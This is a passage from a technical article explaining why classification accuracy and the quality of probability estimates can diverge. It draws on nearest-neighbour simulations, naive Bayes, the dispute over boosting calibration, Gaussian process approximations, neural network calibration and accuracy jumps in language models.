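| 12,800 | 0.083 | 17 | 0.013 | 7,953 |

With 128 times as much data, the best squared error falls by half, but the best classification error falls by a factor of 13.

The squared error improves slowly because, with 20 inputs, even the nearest cases are far away. A cube large enough to hold 17 of 12,800 evenly spread cases spans 72% of the range of every input, including the one that matters. It therefore contains a mixture of events and non-events, which pulls the estimate toward 1/2. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

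At 17 neighbours, the variance is at most about 0.25/17, or 0.015, so most of the squared error of 0.083 is bias. Adding neighbours would reduce the variance very little and add more bias. Classification accuracy depends on how large the standard deviation is compared with the distance between the average estimate and 1/2. Quadrupling the number of neighbours halves the standard deviation, so classification improves as long as the average estimate remains more than half as far from 1/2 as before.

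With 12,800 training cases, the best classifier therefore averages over 7,953 neighbours, or 62% of the training sample. About 6,400 of the training cases are events, so the estimated probability of an event cannot be much above 80%, even if all of them are among the neighbours, or much below 20%. Every true probability is 0 or 1, so an analyst who chose the number of neighbours by accuracy would get nearly perfect classifications but badly over-smoothed probabilities. Accuracy does not determine how much to smooth, either. With 3,200 training cases, Friedman found that the classification error changed little between 500 and 2,000 neighbours.

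### When one class is more common

This protection disappears if the average outcome is not 1/2. Suppose again that a is 0.8 and all true probabilities are 0 or 1, but three quarters of the cases are events. The estimates are now 0.6 for the non-events and 0.8 for the events. Both are above 1/2, so the model predicts the event every time and is wrong on a quarter of all cases. Its squared error is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, which is lower than the 0.16 of the balanced example, where it made no classification errors.

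Friedman repeated the simulation with three times as many events as non-events and the same boundary at 1/2 on the first input. These are the best classification errors, with the number of neighbours in brackets:

| Training cases | Equal classes, threshold 1/2 | Three to one, threshold 1/2 | Three to one, threshold 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.165 (57) | 0.195 (5) | 0.154 (44) |
| 1,600 | 0.039 (773) | 0.141 (7) | 0.043 (772) |
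| 12,800 | 0.013 (7,953) | 0.105 (9) | 0.016 (4,400) |

With unequal classes and the ordinary threshold, the error at 12,800 cases is eight times as high as with equal classes. Events are three times as dense on their side of the boundary, so a large neighbourhood around a non-event can easily contain a majority of events. The boundary bias is then positive, and averaging over more cases makes the wrong answer more consistent. The method classifies best with nine neighbours, fewer than the 14 that minimise the squared error.

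Moving the threshold to 3/4 restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. Friedman does this by subtracting 1/4 from every estimate, which is equivalent to giving each non-event three times the weight of an event. The subtraction improves the classifications but makes the probability estimates worse. The original estimates are about right on average, so subtracting 1/4 from all of them adds about 1/16, or 0.06, to the squared error.

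In the shrinkage model, a true probability of 1/2 becomes an estimate of (1 − a)/2 + a × average outcome, so this is the right threshold. It is 0.7 in the example above, but an analyst who doesn't know a can't calculate it. Friedman suggests choosing the threshold and the number of neighbours together by cross-validation, which tests each combination on training cases held back from the fit.

A threshold of 1/2 can do poorly even when the classes are the same size. In another of Friedman's simulations, half the cases are events, but they all lie in the top quarter of the first input's range, so they are again three times as dense as the non-events. With 12,800 training cases, the lowest error is 9.6% at a threshold of 1/2 and 1.8% at 0.55. A threshold of 3/4, which worked well before, does worse than 1/2 in this simulation.

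When classes are unequal, smoothing estimates toward the average reduces accuracy only if some true probabilities are on the opposite side of 1/2 from the average. Zadrozny and Elkan used records of past donors to a charity, about 5% of whom responded to a new appeal. If almost nobody has a better than even chance of donating, pulling every estimate toward 5% barely reduces accuracy. When Zadrozny and Elkan ran C4.5, a program that builds decision trees and prunes them to maximise accuracy, it removed every branch. The remaining tree was 95% accurate, but it treated all the donors alike and was useless for deciding whom to ask.

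### How far the result extends

Friedman's simulations are simple, with true probabilities that jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary. *Multiclass learning with margin* (Vigogna, Meanti et al., 2022) proves a more general result for problems with a "hard margin", where the most probable class always leads the next by at least some fixed amount. The result covers methods that smooth the fitted function by penalising complexity. As long as the penalty is below a certain level, the smoothed function still picks the right class everywhere, even if it is far from the true function. More data then only has to reduce the variance, and the classification error falls exponentially with sample size.

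Many problems have no such margin, because the true probability passes gradually through 1/2. Hall, Park and Samworth (2008), in *Choice of neighbor order in nearest-neighbor classification*, analysed nearest-neighbour classification in this setting. With n training cases and d inputs, the error above the minimum is approximately

C₁/k + C₂ (k/n)^(4/d)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the problem. The first term comes from variance and the second from bias at the boundary, which moves the place where the estimates cross 1/2. The best k is proportional to n^(4/(d+4)). With 20 inputs, 128 times as much data would multiply it by only about 2.2, whereas in Friedman's balanced simulation it grew by a factor of 140. That simulation is symmetric about the boundary, so smoothing does not move the crossing point.

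In smooth problems, the variance and squared bias of the probability estimate depend on k and n in the same way as the corresponding terms in the classification error. The best k for classification may still be larger than the best k for estimation, but the ratio of the two does not keep growing as n grows. Friedman's expectation that classification needs much more smoothing than estimation is therefore best supported when smoothing does not move the decision boundary.

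Evidence from real data is also mixed. Domingos varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 21 on 30 data sets. Classification error was lowest with one neighbour on 13 data sets and with 21 neighbours on 11, and on average it rose with the number of neighbours. Domingos concluded that this contradicted Friedman's hypothesis, and suggested that the boundary bias had become positive for most cases as the number of neighbours increased. The experiment shows that more smoothing is not a safe default. But it stopped at 21 neighbours, while Friedman's best classifier used 57 even with only 100 training cases, so it did not test the large values Friedman had in mind.

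### The case of naive Bayes

The naive Bayes classifier treats the inputs as independent within each class. It counts how often each input value occurs among events and among non-events, multiplies the frequencies within each class, and uses Bayes' theorem to convert the two products into a probability. The independence assumption is usually false, but the method often classifies well.

*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) compared naive Bayes with three more flexible methods on 28 data sets. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, at 79.1%, while the others averaged between 76.2% and 77.6%. It was more accurate than C4.5 on 19 of the 28. The inputs in many of these data sets depended strongly on one another, but the amount of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's advantage.

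Friedman's explanation is that multiplying separate frequencies over-smooths the probabilities by spreading each class over more combinations of inputs than it occupies. He argued that this would usually make the probabilities too moderate but leave most of them on the right side of 1/2.

Domingos and Pazzani's explanation applies whichever direction the errors take. They prove that naive Bayes makes the best possible decision for a case whenever it gives the higher score to the class that is truly more probable. In their example, naive Bayes gives 99% when the true probability is 51%, which is far too high but still leads to the right decision. They also draw on Friedman's point about variance. In their artificial problems, naive Bayes was more accurate than a rule-producing version of C4.5 with up to about 1,000 training cases, even though with unlimited data naive Bayes would still have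 been wrong about 30% to 35% of the time and the other method would never have been wrong.

Later measurements contradict Friedman on the direction of the error. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* reports that naive Bayes pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, and Zadrozny and Elkan attribute this to positively correlated inputs. On the charity data, naive Bayes ranked people well, but its squared error was 0.1011 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, the same as giving everyone a probability of zero. Giving everyone the base rate would have produced a lower error of 0.0960.

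A small example shows where Friedman's reasoning goes wrong. Suppose events and non-events are equally common, and a symptom is present in 80% of events and 20% of non-events. The true probability of the event, given the symptom, is 80%. Now suppose the data set records the symptom twice, in two identical columns. For the combination "present in both", the frequencies are:

| | Events | Non-events | Probability of the event |
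|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 94% |

Naive Bayes does spread out the frequencies, as Friedman said. Among events, it assigns a total of 32% to combinations where one column is "present" and the other "absent", which never happen. But the estimated probability of an event depends on the ratio between the two classes' frequencies, which has risen from 4 to 16. With ten identical columns, the ratio would be about a million.

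Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but they often share some information. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because naive Bayes treats each additional word as new information.

Counting evidence twice often leaves the decision unchanged. Domingos and Pazzani consider a case with two equally common classes and three inputs, two of them identical and the third independent. Let p be the probability of the event given the repeated input alone, and q the probability given the third input alone. The true odds of the event are p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q), but naive Bayes counts the repeated input twice and so squares the first factor. If both p and q are 0.8, the true probability is 94% and naive Bayes gives 98%. The decision is wrong only when the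 two pieces of evidence conflict and the repeated one is somewhat weaker. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, the true probability is 31% but naive Bayes gives 64%. If all combinations of p and q were equally common, naive Bayes would choose the wrong class in about 10% of them.

Some kinds of dependence produce over-smoothing. In one of Domingos and Pazzani's tests, the event happens when exactly one of two inputs is true. Neither input is informative by itself, so naive Bayes gives a probability of about 1/2 for every case, although the true probability is always 0 or 1. Its accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing. When Domingos and Pazzani joined the two inputs into one, accuracy rose to 100%.

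Friedman's analysis of classification error therefore still holds, but over-smoothing is not a good general explanation of why naive Bayes works. Naive Bayes can classify well because most of its estimates are on the right side of 1/2 and vary little between samples, and over-extreme probabilities can meet both conditions. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of naive Bayes to data on diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease. The classifier ranked pairs of patients correctly 80%, 98% and 92% of the time, respectively, and recalibration improved its probabilities on all three data sets.

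### Better probabilities can classify worse

Friedman showed that better probability estimates need not improve classification and can even make it worse. In the balanced simulation with 12,800 training cases, reducing the number of neighbours from 7,953 to 17 improves the probability estimates but makes classification less accurate. Researchers had often tried to improve classification by improving the probability estimates, but this effort may be wasted if only the class matters.

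If probability estimates are nearly perfect, the classification error must be close to its minimum. An estimate falls on the wrong side of 1/2 only if it differs from the true probability η by at least |η − 1/2|, and the wrong decision then adds |2η − 1|, twice that amount, to the classification error. The average classification error therefore exceeds the minimum by at most twice the average absolute error of the probabilities. Hall and colleagues mention a bound of this kind and show that nearest-neighbour classifiers in smooth problems converge much faster than the bound guarantees.

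The guarantee is too weak to help with most real models. If we know only the squared error, we can use its square root as an upper limit on the average absolute error. The best squared error in Friedman's simulation was 0.083, which gives a bound of 58% on the classification error, worse than tossing a coin. Guaranteeing a classification error within one percentage point of the minimum would require a squared error of 0.000025 or less.

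## Experiments in which errors match and probabilities do not

Friedman's nearest-neighbour estimates classified well even though they were too moderate. Later experiments found that widely used methods also classified well while producing probabilities that were too moderate or too extreme. Researchers have studied boosting most closely and have reported both kinds of error.

### Boosted trees on data with known probabilities

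Boosting combines many small decision trees into one classifier. The best-known version, AdaBoost, starts by giving every training case the same weight and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a small tree to the weighted cases. The tree outputs +1 for an event and −1 for no event.
2. Find ε, the weighted share of cases that the tree gets wrong.
3. Multiply the tree's output by α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) and add it to a running score F.
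4. Raise the weights of the cases the tree got wrong and lower the others, so that the next tree concentrates on the mistakes.

After the last round, the classifier predicts an event wherever F is above zero. F is not a probability, but in 2000 Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that boosting resembles logistic regression and proposed a formula to convert it:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−2F))

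"Additive Logistic Regression: A Statistical View of Boosting" uses a logistic function to convert AdaBoost's scores into probabilities. A score of zero becomes a probability of 1/2, so the conversion leaves every classification unchanged. The paper also introduced LogitBoost, a variant that minimises log loss directly.

In *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation* (2007), Mease, Wyner and Buja tested boosting's probability estimates on simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. In one simulation, the inputs are the coordinates of a point in a square 50 units wide. The event is certain within 8 units of the centre and impossible beyond 28 units, and its probability falls linearly in between. About 70% of the square has a true probability between 10% and 90%. With 1,000 training points, AdaBoost and LogitBoost both gave roughly the right probabilities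 after 5 rounds. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave almost every point a probability above 90% or below 10%, and AdaBoost's estimates had also moved towards these extremes, but less far. The boundary where the estimates cross 50% stayed stable and quite accurate throughout.

The main simulation has ten inputs, six of which affect the event. In its noisier version, even a classifier that knew the true probabilities would be wrong on 22% to 24% of the test cases. These are the results after 800 rounds, with two other methods for comparison:

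| | Error, 500 training cases | Excess Brier | Log loss | Error, 5,000 training cases | Excess Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 34% | 0.19 | 1.04 | 28% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| LogitBoost | 36% | 0.19 | 1.06 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 36% | 0.06 | 0.61 | 27% | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 37% | 0.07 | 0.63 | 30% | 0.05 | 0.57 |

With 500 training cases, AdaBoost made the fewest errors, but its excess Brier score was three times that of the random forest, which averages many trees grown on random variations of the data. AdaBoost's log loss was also much worse than 0.69, the log loss of a constant forecast of 1/2. With 5,000 cases, the two versions of boosting differed by one percentage point in error rate and by a factor of three in excess Brier score.

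Before computing the log losses, Mease and colleagues raised every forecast below 5% to 5% and lowered every forecast above 95% to 95%. Without this step, the log losses would have been even higher. If all the forecasts were at one of these limits and 34% were on the wrong side, the log loss would be 0.34 × 3.00 + 0.66 × 0.05 = 1.05. AdaBoost's log loss was 1.04, so nearly all of its forecasts were probably at the limits.

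With 500 training cases, the classification error on new data tended to fall over the 800 rounds, while the squared error and log loss tended to rise. For example, cases with true probabilities between 70% and 80% should have scores between 0.42 and 0.69 under the conversion formula, but their median score grew roughly linearly and passed 6 by round 800. A score of 6 corresponds to a probability above 99.999%. An analyst could have obtained almost any probability above 1/2 for these cases by choosing when to stop.

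The scores grow because the trees are flexible enough to classify every training case correctly. Once they do, multiplying all the scores by 2 or by 100 changes no classification but lowers the training loss, so the fitting procedure keeps increasing their magnitude. New cases receive large scores too, including those whose outcomes are far from certain.

Extreme forecasts sometimes do little harm when the true probabilities are also extreme. In a less noisy version with 5,000 training cases, where the lowest possible error was 3%, AdaBoost had an error of 10% and an excess Brier score of only 0.05. But in a simulation with 1,000 inputs, where every true probability was 3% or 97%, AdaBoost's probabilities got worse from the first round while its classifications improved. It ended with an error of 34% and an excess Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.22 (0.47²) that a constant forecast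 of 1/2 would have had.

For real data, Mease and colleagues had to score the forecasts against outcomes. On 208 sonar recordings, AdaBoost's error rate was 11% and its Brier score was 0.11. The two numbers agree because a forecast of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. On positions from the game Connect Four, accuracy and the proper scores favoured different models:

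| | Error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 22% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 24% | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Mease and colleagues also got better probabilities from boosting without changing its classifications at a threshold of 50%. They trained nine classifiers, one for each threshold from 10% to 90%, and estimated each case's probability from where its classification switched from "event" to "no event". A case classified as an event at 70% but not at 80% gets a probability of 75%. They set each threshold by changing the mix of training cases. For 90%, for example, they used nine copies of each non-event, adding a little random noise to the copies because boosting otherwise comes to ignore duplicates. In the noisy simulation with 500 cases, the method reduced the excess Brier score from 0.19 to 0.07. The data therefore contained the information needed for reasonable probabilities,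 and boosting could extract it one threshold at a time.

### The dispute over what boosting estimates

*Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (Mease and Wyner, 2008) followed up these results with a broader argument against the idea that boosting works because it resembles logistic regression. Mease and Wyner simulated cases with 20 inputs between 0 and 1. The true probability of one class was 90% if the first five inputs added up to more than 2.5, and 10% otherwise. With 200 training cases and eight-leaf trees, almost all of AdaBoost's probability estimates were above 99% or below 1% after ten rounds. The classification error still kept falling, and averaged 24.6% after 1,000 rounds.

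In this simulation, the loss that AdaBoost minimises on the training data rose on new data from the start. An analyst who stopped when that loss began to rise would have stopped after one round and given up most of the gain in accuracy.

The journal published six replies. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani reran the simulation with "stumps", trees that make a single split, and multiplied each tree's contribution by 0.1, a technique called shrinkage. This gave fewer errors than the eight-leaf trees. The probabilities were most accurate after 250 rounds but were too close to 1/2 at that point, so Friedman and colleagues called them "underfit, rather than overfit". Mease and Wyner answered that the stumps made fewer errors only if the analyst stopped before about 600 rounds, and that in practice nobody knows the best stopping point.

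Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu ran a simulation in which the log-odds were a simple sum of the inputs. Every version of boosting they tried eventually gave probabilities that were far too extreme, but the probabilities from early rounds were quite reasonable. LogitBoost with early stopping had both the lowest classification error and the best probabilities. But they ran the simulation only once. When Mease and Wyner averaged 100 runs of AdaBoost, the eight-leaf trees had the lower classification error after 1,000 rounds and showed no sign of overfitting. They did not disagree about the probabilities, and added that random forests or even logistic regression usually estimate probabilities better than boosting does.

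Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov also found that boosting's probabilities deteriorated much faster than its classifications, but they were less troubled by this because most of the error in the scores in their example came from cases that were easy to classify. They wrote that boosting failed "where it does not really matter", but those errors are unimportant only to a user whose threshold is 1/2. Mease and Wyner also disputed that the errors were mostly in easy cases, because the typical error in the probabilities, as opposed to the scores, was largest for cases with probabilities near 1/2.

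Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who invented AdaBoost, sided with Mease and Wyner, noting that a classifier can perform well even if its probability estimates are inaccurate, as long as they fall on the right side of 1/2. Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle agreed that the standard explanations of boosting were incomplete, but questioned the reliance on classification error. They thought better probability estimates were worth some loss of classification accuracy when the analyst wants to interpret the model.

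Some of LogitBoost's poor scores at 800 rounds in the 2007 experiments may be due to a numerical failure. Kristin Bennett repeated another of the simulations with essentially the same program and found that LogitBoost's calculations broke down after about 375 rounds, when its steps became too large for the tiny remaining training loss. Until then, it classified about as well as AdaBoost. This failure cannot explain why AdaBoost's probabilities also became too extreme.

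The two sides therefore agreed more about probabilities than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both accepted that boosting for hundreds of rounds without shrinkage tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They disagreed about whether preventing this makes the classifications worse, and about whether boosting's similarity to logistic regression explains why it classifies so well.

### Too extreme or too moderate?

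The earlier paper *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005) seems to contradict these findings. It reported that boosted trees and boosted stumps push probabilities too far from 0 and 1. The study covered seven algorithms and seven test problems, with 2,000 models for each problem, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

Most of the conflict arises because the analysts turned the score F into a probability in different ways. An alternative to the logistic formula is the share of the vote. Each tree votes for or against the event with weight α, and the probability estimate is the share of the total weight in favour, which lies between 0 and 1.

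Suppose a case has a true probability of 75%. Every tree has a weighted error of 45%, so each α is 0.1, and the case's score rises steadily to 6 by round 800, about as in the simulation by Mease and colleagues. The two conversions then give:

| Rounds | Score F | Total weight of votes | Share of the vote | Logistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.375 | 5 | 54% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 10 | 54% | 82% |
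| 800 | 6 | 80 | 54% | 99.999% |

The share of the vote stays at 54% because the score and the total weight grow together. The logistic formula uses only the score, so its probability passes the true value near round 73 and continues toward 1. The same 800 trees therefore give a probability that is too close to 50% under one conversion and too close to 1 under the other, although both classify the case identically.

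The 2005 study attributes the distortion to boosting being a "maximum margin" method. A case's margin is the weight of the votes for the correct class minus the weight of the votes against it, divided by the total weight. This is the share of the vote on a different scale, so the study probably measured something close to the fourth column, while Mease and colleagues measured the fifth.

The probabilities also depend on when boosting stops. Even with the logistic formula, the probabilities in this example are too low at round 50 and too high at round 100, and Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani's shrunken stumps were still too moderate after 250 rounds. Whether boosting is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on the conversion, the number of rounds, the size of the trees and the amount of shrinkage, and a table of error rates shows none of these.

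### Two approximations to the same classifier

Sometimes the mismatch comes from the approximation used to fit a model. A Gaussian process classifier assigns each case a hidden score f and converts it into a probability, Φ(f), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Before training, the scores have a normal distribution centered on zero, with similar scores for cases with similar inputs. The training outcomes then make some scores more plausible than others. Computing the resulting distribution exactly is impractical, so analysts approximate it with a normal distribution.

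*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) compared two ways to choose that normal distribution. Laplace's method centres it on the most plausible set of scores and takes its width from the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) adjusts it step by step to match the mean and variance of each score. The comparison also included a slow sampling method that approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough.

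Their simplest illustration has one case, whose score has a standard deviation of 5 before the outcome is known. Suppose the event happens. This nearly rules out large negative scores but leaves large positive ones plausible, so the distribution becomes lopsided, with its peak at about 1.9 and its mean at about 3.9. Laplace's method uses the peak and so underestimates the score. The resulting probabilities that a second case with the same inputs is also an event are:

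| Method | Probability of a second event |
|---|---|
| Exact | 91% |
| EP | 88% |
| Laplace | 77% |

All three are above 1/2, so they give the same classification. With many training cases, the gap between the peak and the mean can become much larger.

Kuss and Rasmussen then tested both methods and a support vector machine (SVM) on standard data sets. An SVM finds a boundary between the classes but doesn't produce probabilities, so they fitted an S-shaped curve to convert its output into probabilities. They scored the probabilities by information, the improvement in average log score over a forecast of the base rate, measured in bits. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1 bit when the two classes are equally common.

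| | Laplace: error | Information | EP: error | Information | SVM: error | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs (sex) | 2.0% | 0.682 | 2.0% | 0.908 | 2.0% | 0.047 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 2.3% | 0.849 | 2.2% | 0.902 | 2.0% | 0.918 |
| Breast cancer | 3.2% | 0.804 | 3.2% | 0.805 | 3.2% | 0.795 |
| Diabetes | 22.8% | 0.252 | 22.6% | 0.253 | 23.0% | 0.232 |

On the crab data, EP, Laplace and the SVM each misclassified the sex of 4 of the 200 crabs. The geometric mean of the probabilities each method gave to the correct sex was 94% for EP, 80% for Laplace and 52% for the SVM. We calculated these means from each method's information score, using the fact that the sexes are equally common in the data set.

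The SVM's probabilities were too extreme, whereas Laplace's were too cautious. Kuss and Rasmussen report that the SVM predicted the wrong sex with great certainty for some crabs. Its total log penalty over the 200 crabs was about 191 bits. If the 196 correct predictions added almost nothing to that total, the four errors added about 48 bits each, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in 100 trillion for the correct sex. The probabilities were probably this extreme because the analysts fitted the S-shaped curve to held-out cases with very few errors, which gave little indication of how often a confident prediction would fail.

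On the digits, this caution can be large for a single case. For one image, Laplace's method gave a probability of about 18%, while EP gave less than 0.1% and agreed closely with the sampling method. Both values are below 1/2, so they give the same classification, but a user with a threshold of 10% would act on one and not the other. In *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, a shorter version of the study, Kuss and Rasmussen call Laplace's probabilities "grossly inaccurate" even for some training cases, but note that the sign of the score is mostly right.

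On the breast cancer and diabetes data, the two approximations gave almost identical results on both measures. The approximations differ little when the scores are small, because the outcomes then skew the distribution less. An analyst who had tested only these two data sets would have concluded that the choice of method did not matter.

### A tie in accuracy among bridge models

*Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (Yasuno, Kobayashi and Sakaguchi, 2026) shows that a selection rule based on accuracy can choose a model with very poor probability estimates. The models predict how parts of bridges deteriorate between inspections. Inspectors rate the condition of each part on a scale. A model gives a probability for each possible rating at the next inspection, based on the current rating, the time until that inspection,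 and the bridge's age, length, area and traffic.

The four bridge variables have very different units, so the researchers rescaled them before fitting the model by maximum likelihood. They compared four ways of doing this on ten types of bridge part, and kept any version that no other version beat on both accuracy and fitting time. One of the four, the Box–Cox transformation, raises each variable to a power estimated from the data. The fitting procedure succeeded with it for only four of the ten parts, but it was often very fast, and the rule selected it three times:

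| | Box–Cox accuracy | Box–Cox log loss | Log loss of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 48.3% | 14.26 | 1.98 to 2.05 |
| Cross girders | 39.6% | 16.64 | 2.97 to 3.44 |
| Slope protection | 47.4% | 13.85 | about 1.28 |

For slope protection, the methods tied on accuracy, and for the other two parts they were within three percentage points of each other. The log loss was between about 5 and 11 times as high with Box–Cox. (The paper's abstract puts the range at 7 to 13, which is somewhat higher than its own table supports.)

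The log losses also show that the Box–Cox model was overconfident. To avoid infinite penalties, Yasuno and colleagues replaced any probability below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², so the largest possible penalty for one prediction was 27.6. The model for bearings was wrong 51.7% of the time, and 0.517 × 27.6 = 14.27, almost exactly its log loss. The same calculation gives 16.7 for cross girders and 14.5 for slope protection, also close to the actual values. The model must therefore have put nearly all of its probability on one rating each time, even though it was wrong about half the time or more.

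The tenfold difference depends as much on that choice of minimum as on the model. With a minimum of 5%, which Mease and colleagues used, the Box–Cox model for slope protection would have scored about 1.6, not far above the alternatives' 1.28, and the ranking would probably be the same. The slope protection result also rests on only 27 training cases and 38 test cases.

Yasuno and colleagues suggest that a power estimated from so few cases may distort new values that fall outside the training range, but they did not test this explanation. They recommend standardising each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the only method that worked for all ten parts. They also recommend checking the log loss before accepting a faster alternative.

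### Neural networks

The 2005 study that found boosted trees' probabilities too moderate also reported that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities, but those networks were small by later standards. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than its accuracy justified, while a five-layer 1990s-style network was not. During training, the deep network's log loss on new images began to rise while its classification error was still falling, as also happens in boosting. Like boosted trees, a large network can classify nearly all its training cases correctly and then lower its training loss further by making its predictions more extreme.

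The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares two versions of the language model GPT-4 that did about equally well on a set of exams. The first, trained only to predict text, gave probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions that closely matched how often those answers were right. The second was trained further, partly on human ratings of the model's responses, and its probabilities matched much less closely.

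### Accuracy and probability as language models grow

Accuracy can also misrepresent how fast a model improves. Researchers often plot a language model's accuracy on a task against the model's size or training computation. On some tasks, the curve stays near zero over a wide range and then rises steeply, which can look as if the model has suddenly gained a new ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the measure. A language model writes its answer in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the grader accepts it only if all ten are right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

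| Chance of each token being right | Log loss per token | Chance of the whole answer being right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

As the probability a model gives each correct token rises from 50% to 70%, the log loss per token falls by almost half, but accuracy on the whole answer rises by less than three percentage points. On a test with 50 questions, a researcher might see no correct answers at either level. In arithmetic experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 family, Schaeffer and colleagues found that improvement looked much smoother when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. With larger tests, they also found that some of the smaller models had an accuracy above zero.

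Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in accuracy in another way. If the model always picks its most probable option, its answer changes from wrong to right when the correct option becomes more probable than every wrong one. Suppose the correct option rises from 34% to 36% while the most probable wrong option stays at 35%. Accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1, but log loss falls only from 1.08 to 1.02. Accuracy on the whole test jumps only if many answers change at about the same point; otherwise it rises gradually.

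Predicting accuracy requires knowing both the probability a model gives the correct option and how it divides the rest among the wrong ones. A model that gives the correct option 40% still answers wrongly if another option gets 45%, but one that gives it only 30% answers correctly if three other options share the remaining 70% almost equally.

Some jumps in accuracy also appear under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their log loss on training text instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that loss fell below a certain value, even when measured with continuous metrics such as the Brier score. A jump in accuracy can therefore accompany either gradual or abrupt improvement in the underlying probabilities, and researchers have to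 examine those probabilities to tell which has occurred.

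## When fitting by log-likelihood over-smooths probabilities

Laplace's method gave 77% where the exact answer was 91%, so a poor approximation can over-smooth by itself. But over-smoothing also appears when the computer minimises the log loss exactly. The log score is strictly proper, so with unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any probability for any inputs would converge to the true probabilities. Buja and colleagues call this property Fisher consistency. If an exactly fitted model over-smooths, the cause must therefore lie in the data, the form of the model or a deliberate choice by the analyst.

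### Scarce data and imaginary cases

Suppose an engineer tests a component 20 times and it never fails. If p is the chance of failure in each trial, the likelihood of these results is (1 − p)²⁰, which is highest at p = 0. Under that estimate, a failure in the next trial would have infinite log loss. When data is scarce, plain maximum likelihood gives estimates that are too extreme, and the over-smoothing comes from the usual remedy, which pulls them away from 0 and 1.

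That remedy works like the Laplace correction but adds only half an imaginary case to each outcome. With no failures in 20 trials, it gives a failure probability of (0 + 0.5)/(20 + 1), or about 0.024. If the component's true chance of failure is 0.001, the estimate is about 24 times the true value.

The estimate still has a good justification. Before the test, many values of p are possible, and 20 trials without a failure make the small ones more plausible without ruling out the others. Averaging these values, weighted by their plausibility, gives a figure above zero because p can be larger than zero but not smaller. Adding half a case to each outcome gives exactly this average if the engineer starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior distribution that puts extra weight near 0 and 1.

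Such an average can be calibrated overall and wrong for every component. For example, if 700 of 1,000 components fail in 10% of trials and the other 300 fail in 0.1%, then after 20 trials each, about 85 of the first group and 294 of the second will have no failures. Their test records are identical, so the records can't show which group a component belongs to. About 8.8 of these 379 components, or 2.3%, will fail in the next trial, so an estimate of 2.4% is almost perfectly calibrated. But it is 24 times too high for the 294 good components and about four times too low for the 85 bad ones.

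The estimate's calibration depends on the mixture of failure rates among the components. If all 1,000 components had a failure rate of 0.1%, about 980 would have no recorded failures, and the estimate would imply 23 failures among them in the next trial, when the expected number is one.

Imaginary cases do much more damage when there are thousands of possible outcomes. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, compared ways of estimating the probability of the next word from counts of word pairs and triples. Most possible pairs never occur in the training text, so maximum likelihood gives them a probability of zero. One of their vocabularies had 53,850 words. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times and one particular word follows it 500 times. Adding one imaginary case for every word in the vocabulary lowers the probability of that follower from 50%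 to 501/54,850, or 0.9%. Words that never followed the first word receive at least 97% of the total probability.

Chen and Goodman also tried adding a smaller amount, tuned on separate text, but found that additive smoothing still performed poorly. It also treats all unseen pairs alike. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, both get the same probability, although "the" is far more common. Methods that mix pair frequencies with each word's overall frequency, in proportions set on held-out text, did consistently well. They still shrink the estimates, but toward a more sensible value, and they shrink them less where there is more data.

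### Wrong labels

More data does not help if some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose 2% of the labels in a training set are wrong, at random. A case then has the label "event" with probability

q = 0.98η + 0.02(1 − η) = 0.96η + 0.02

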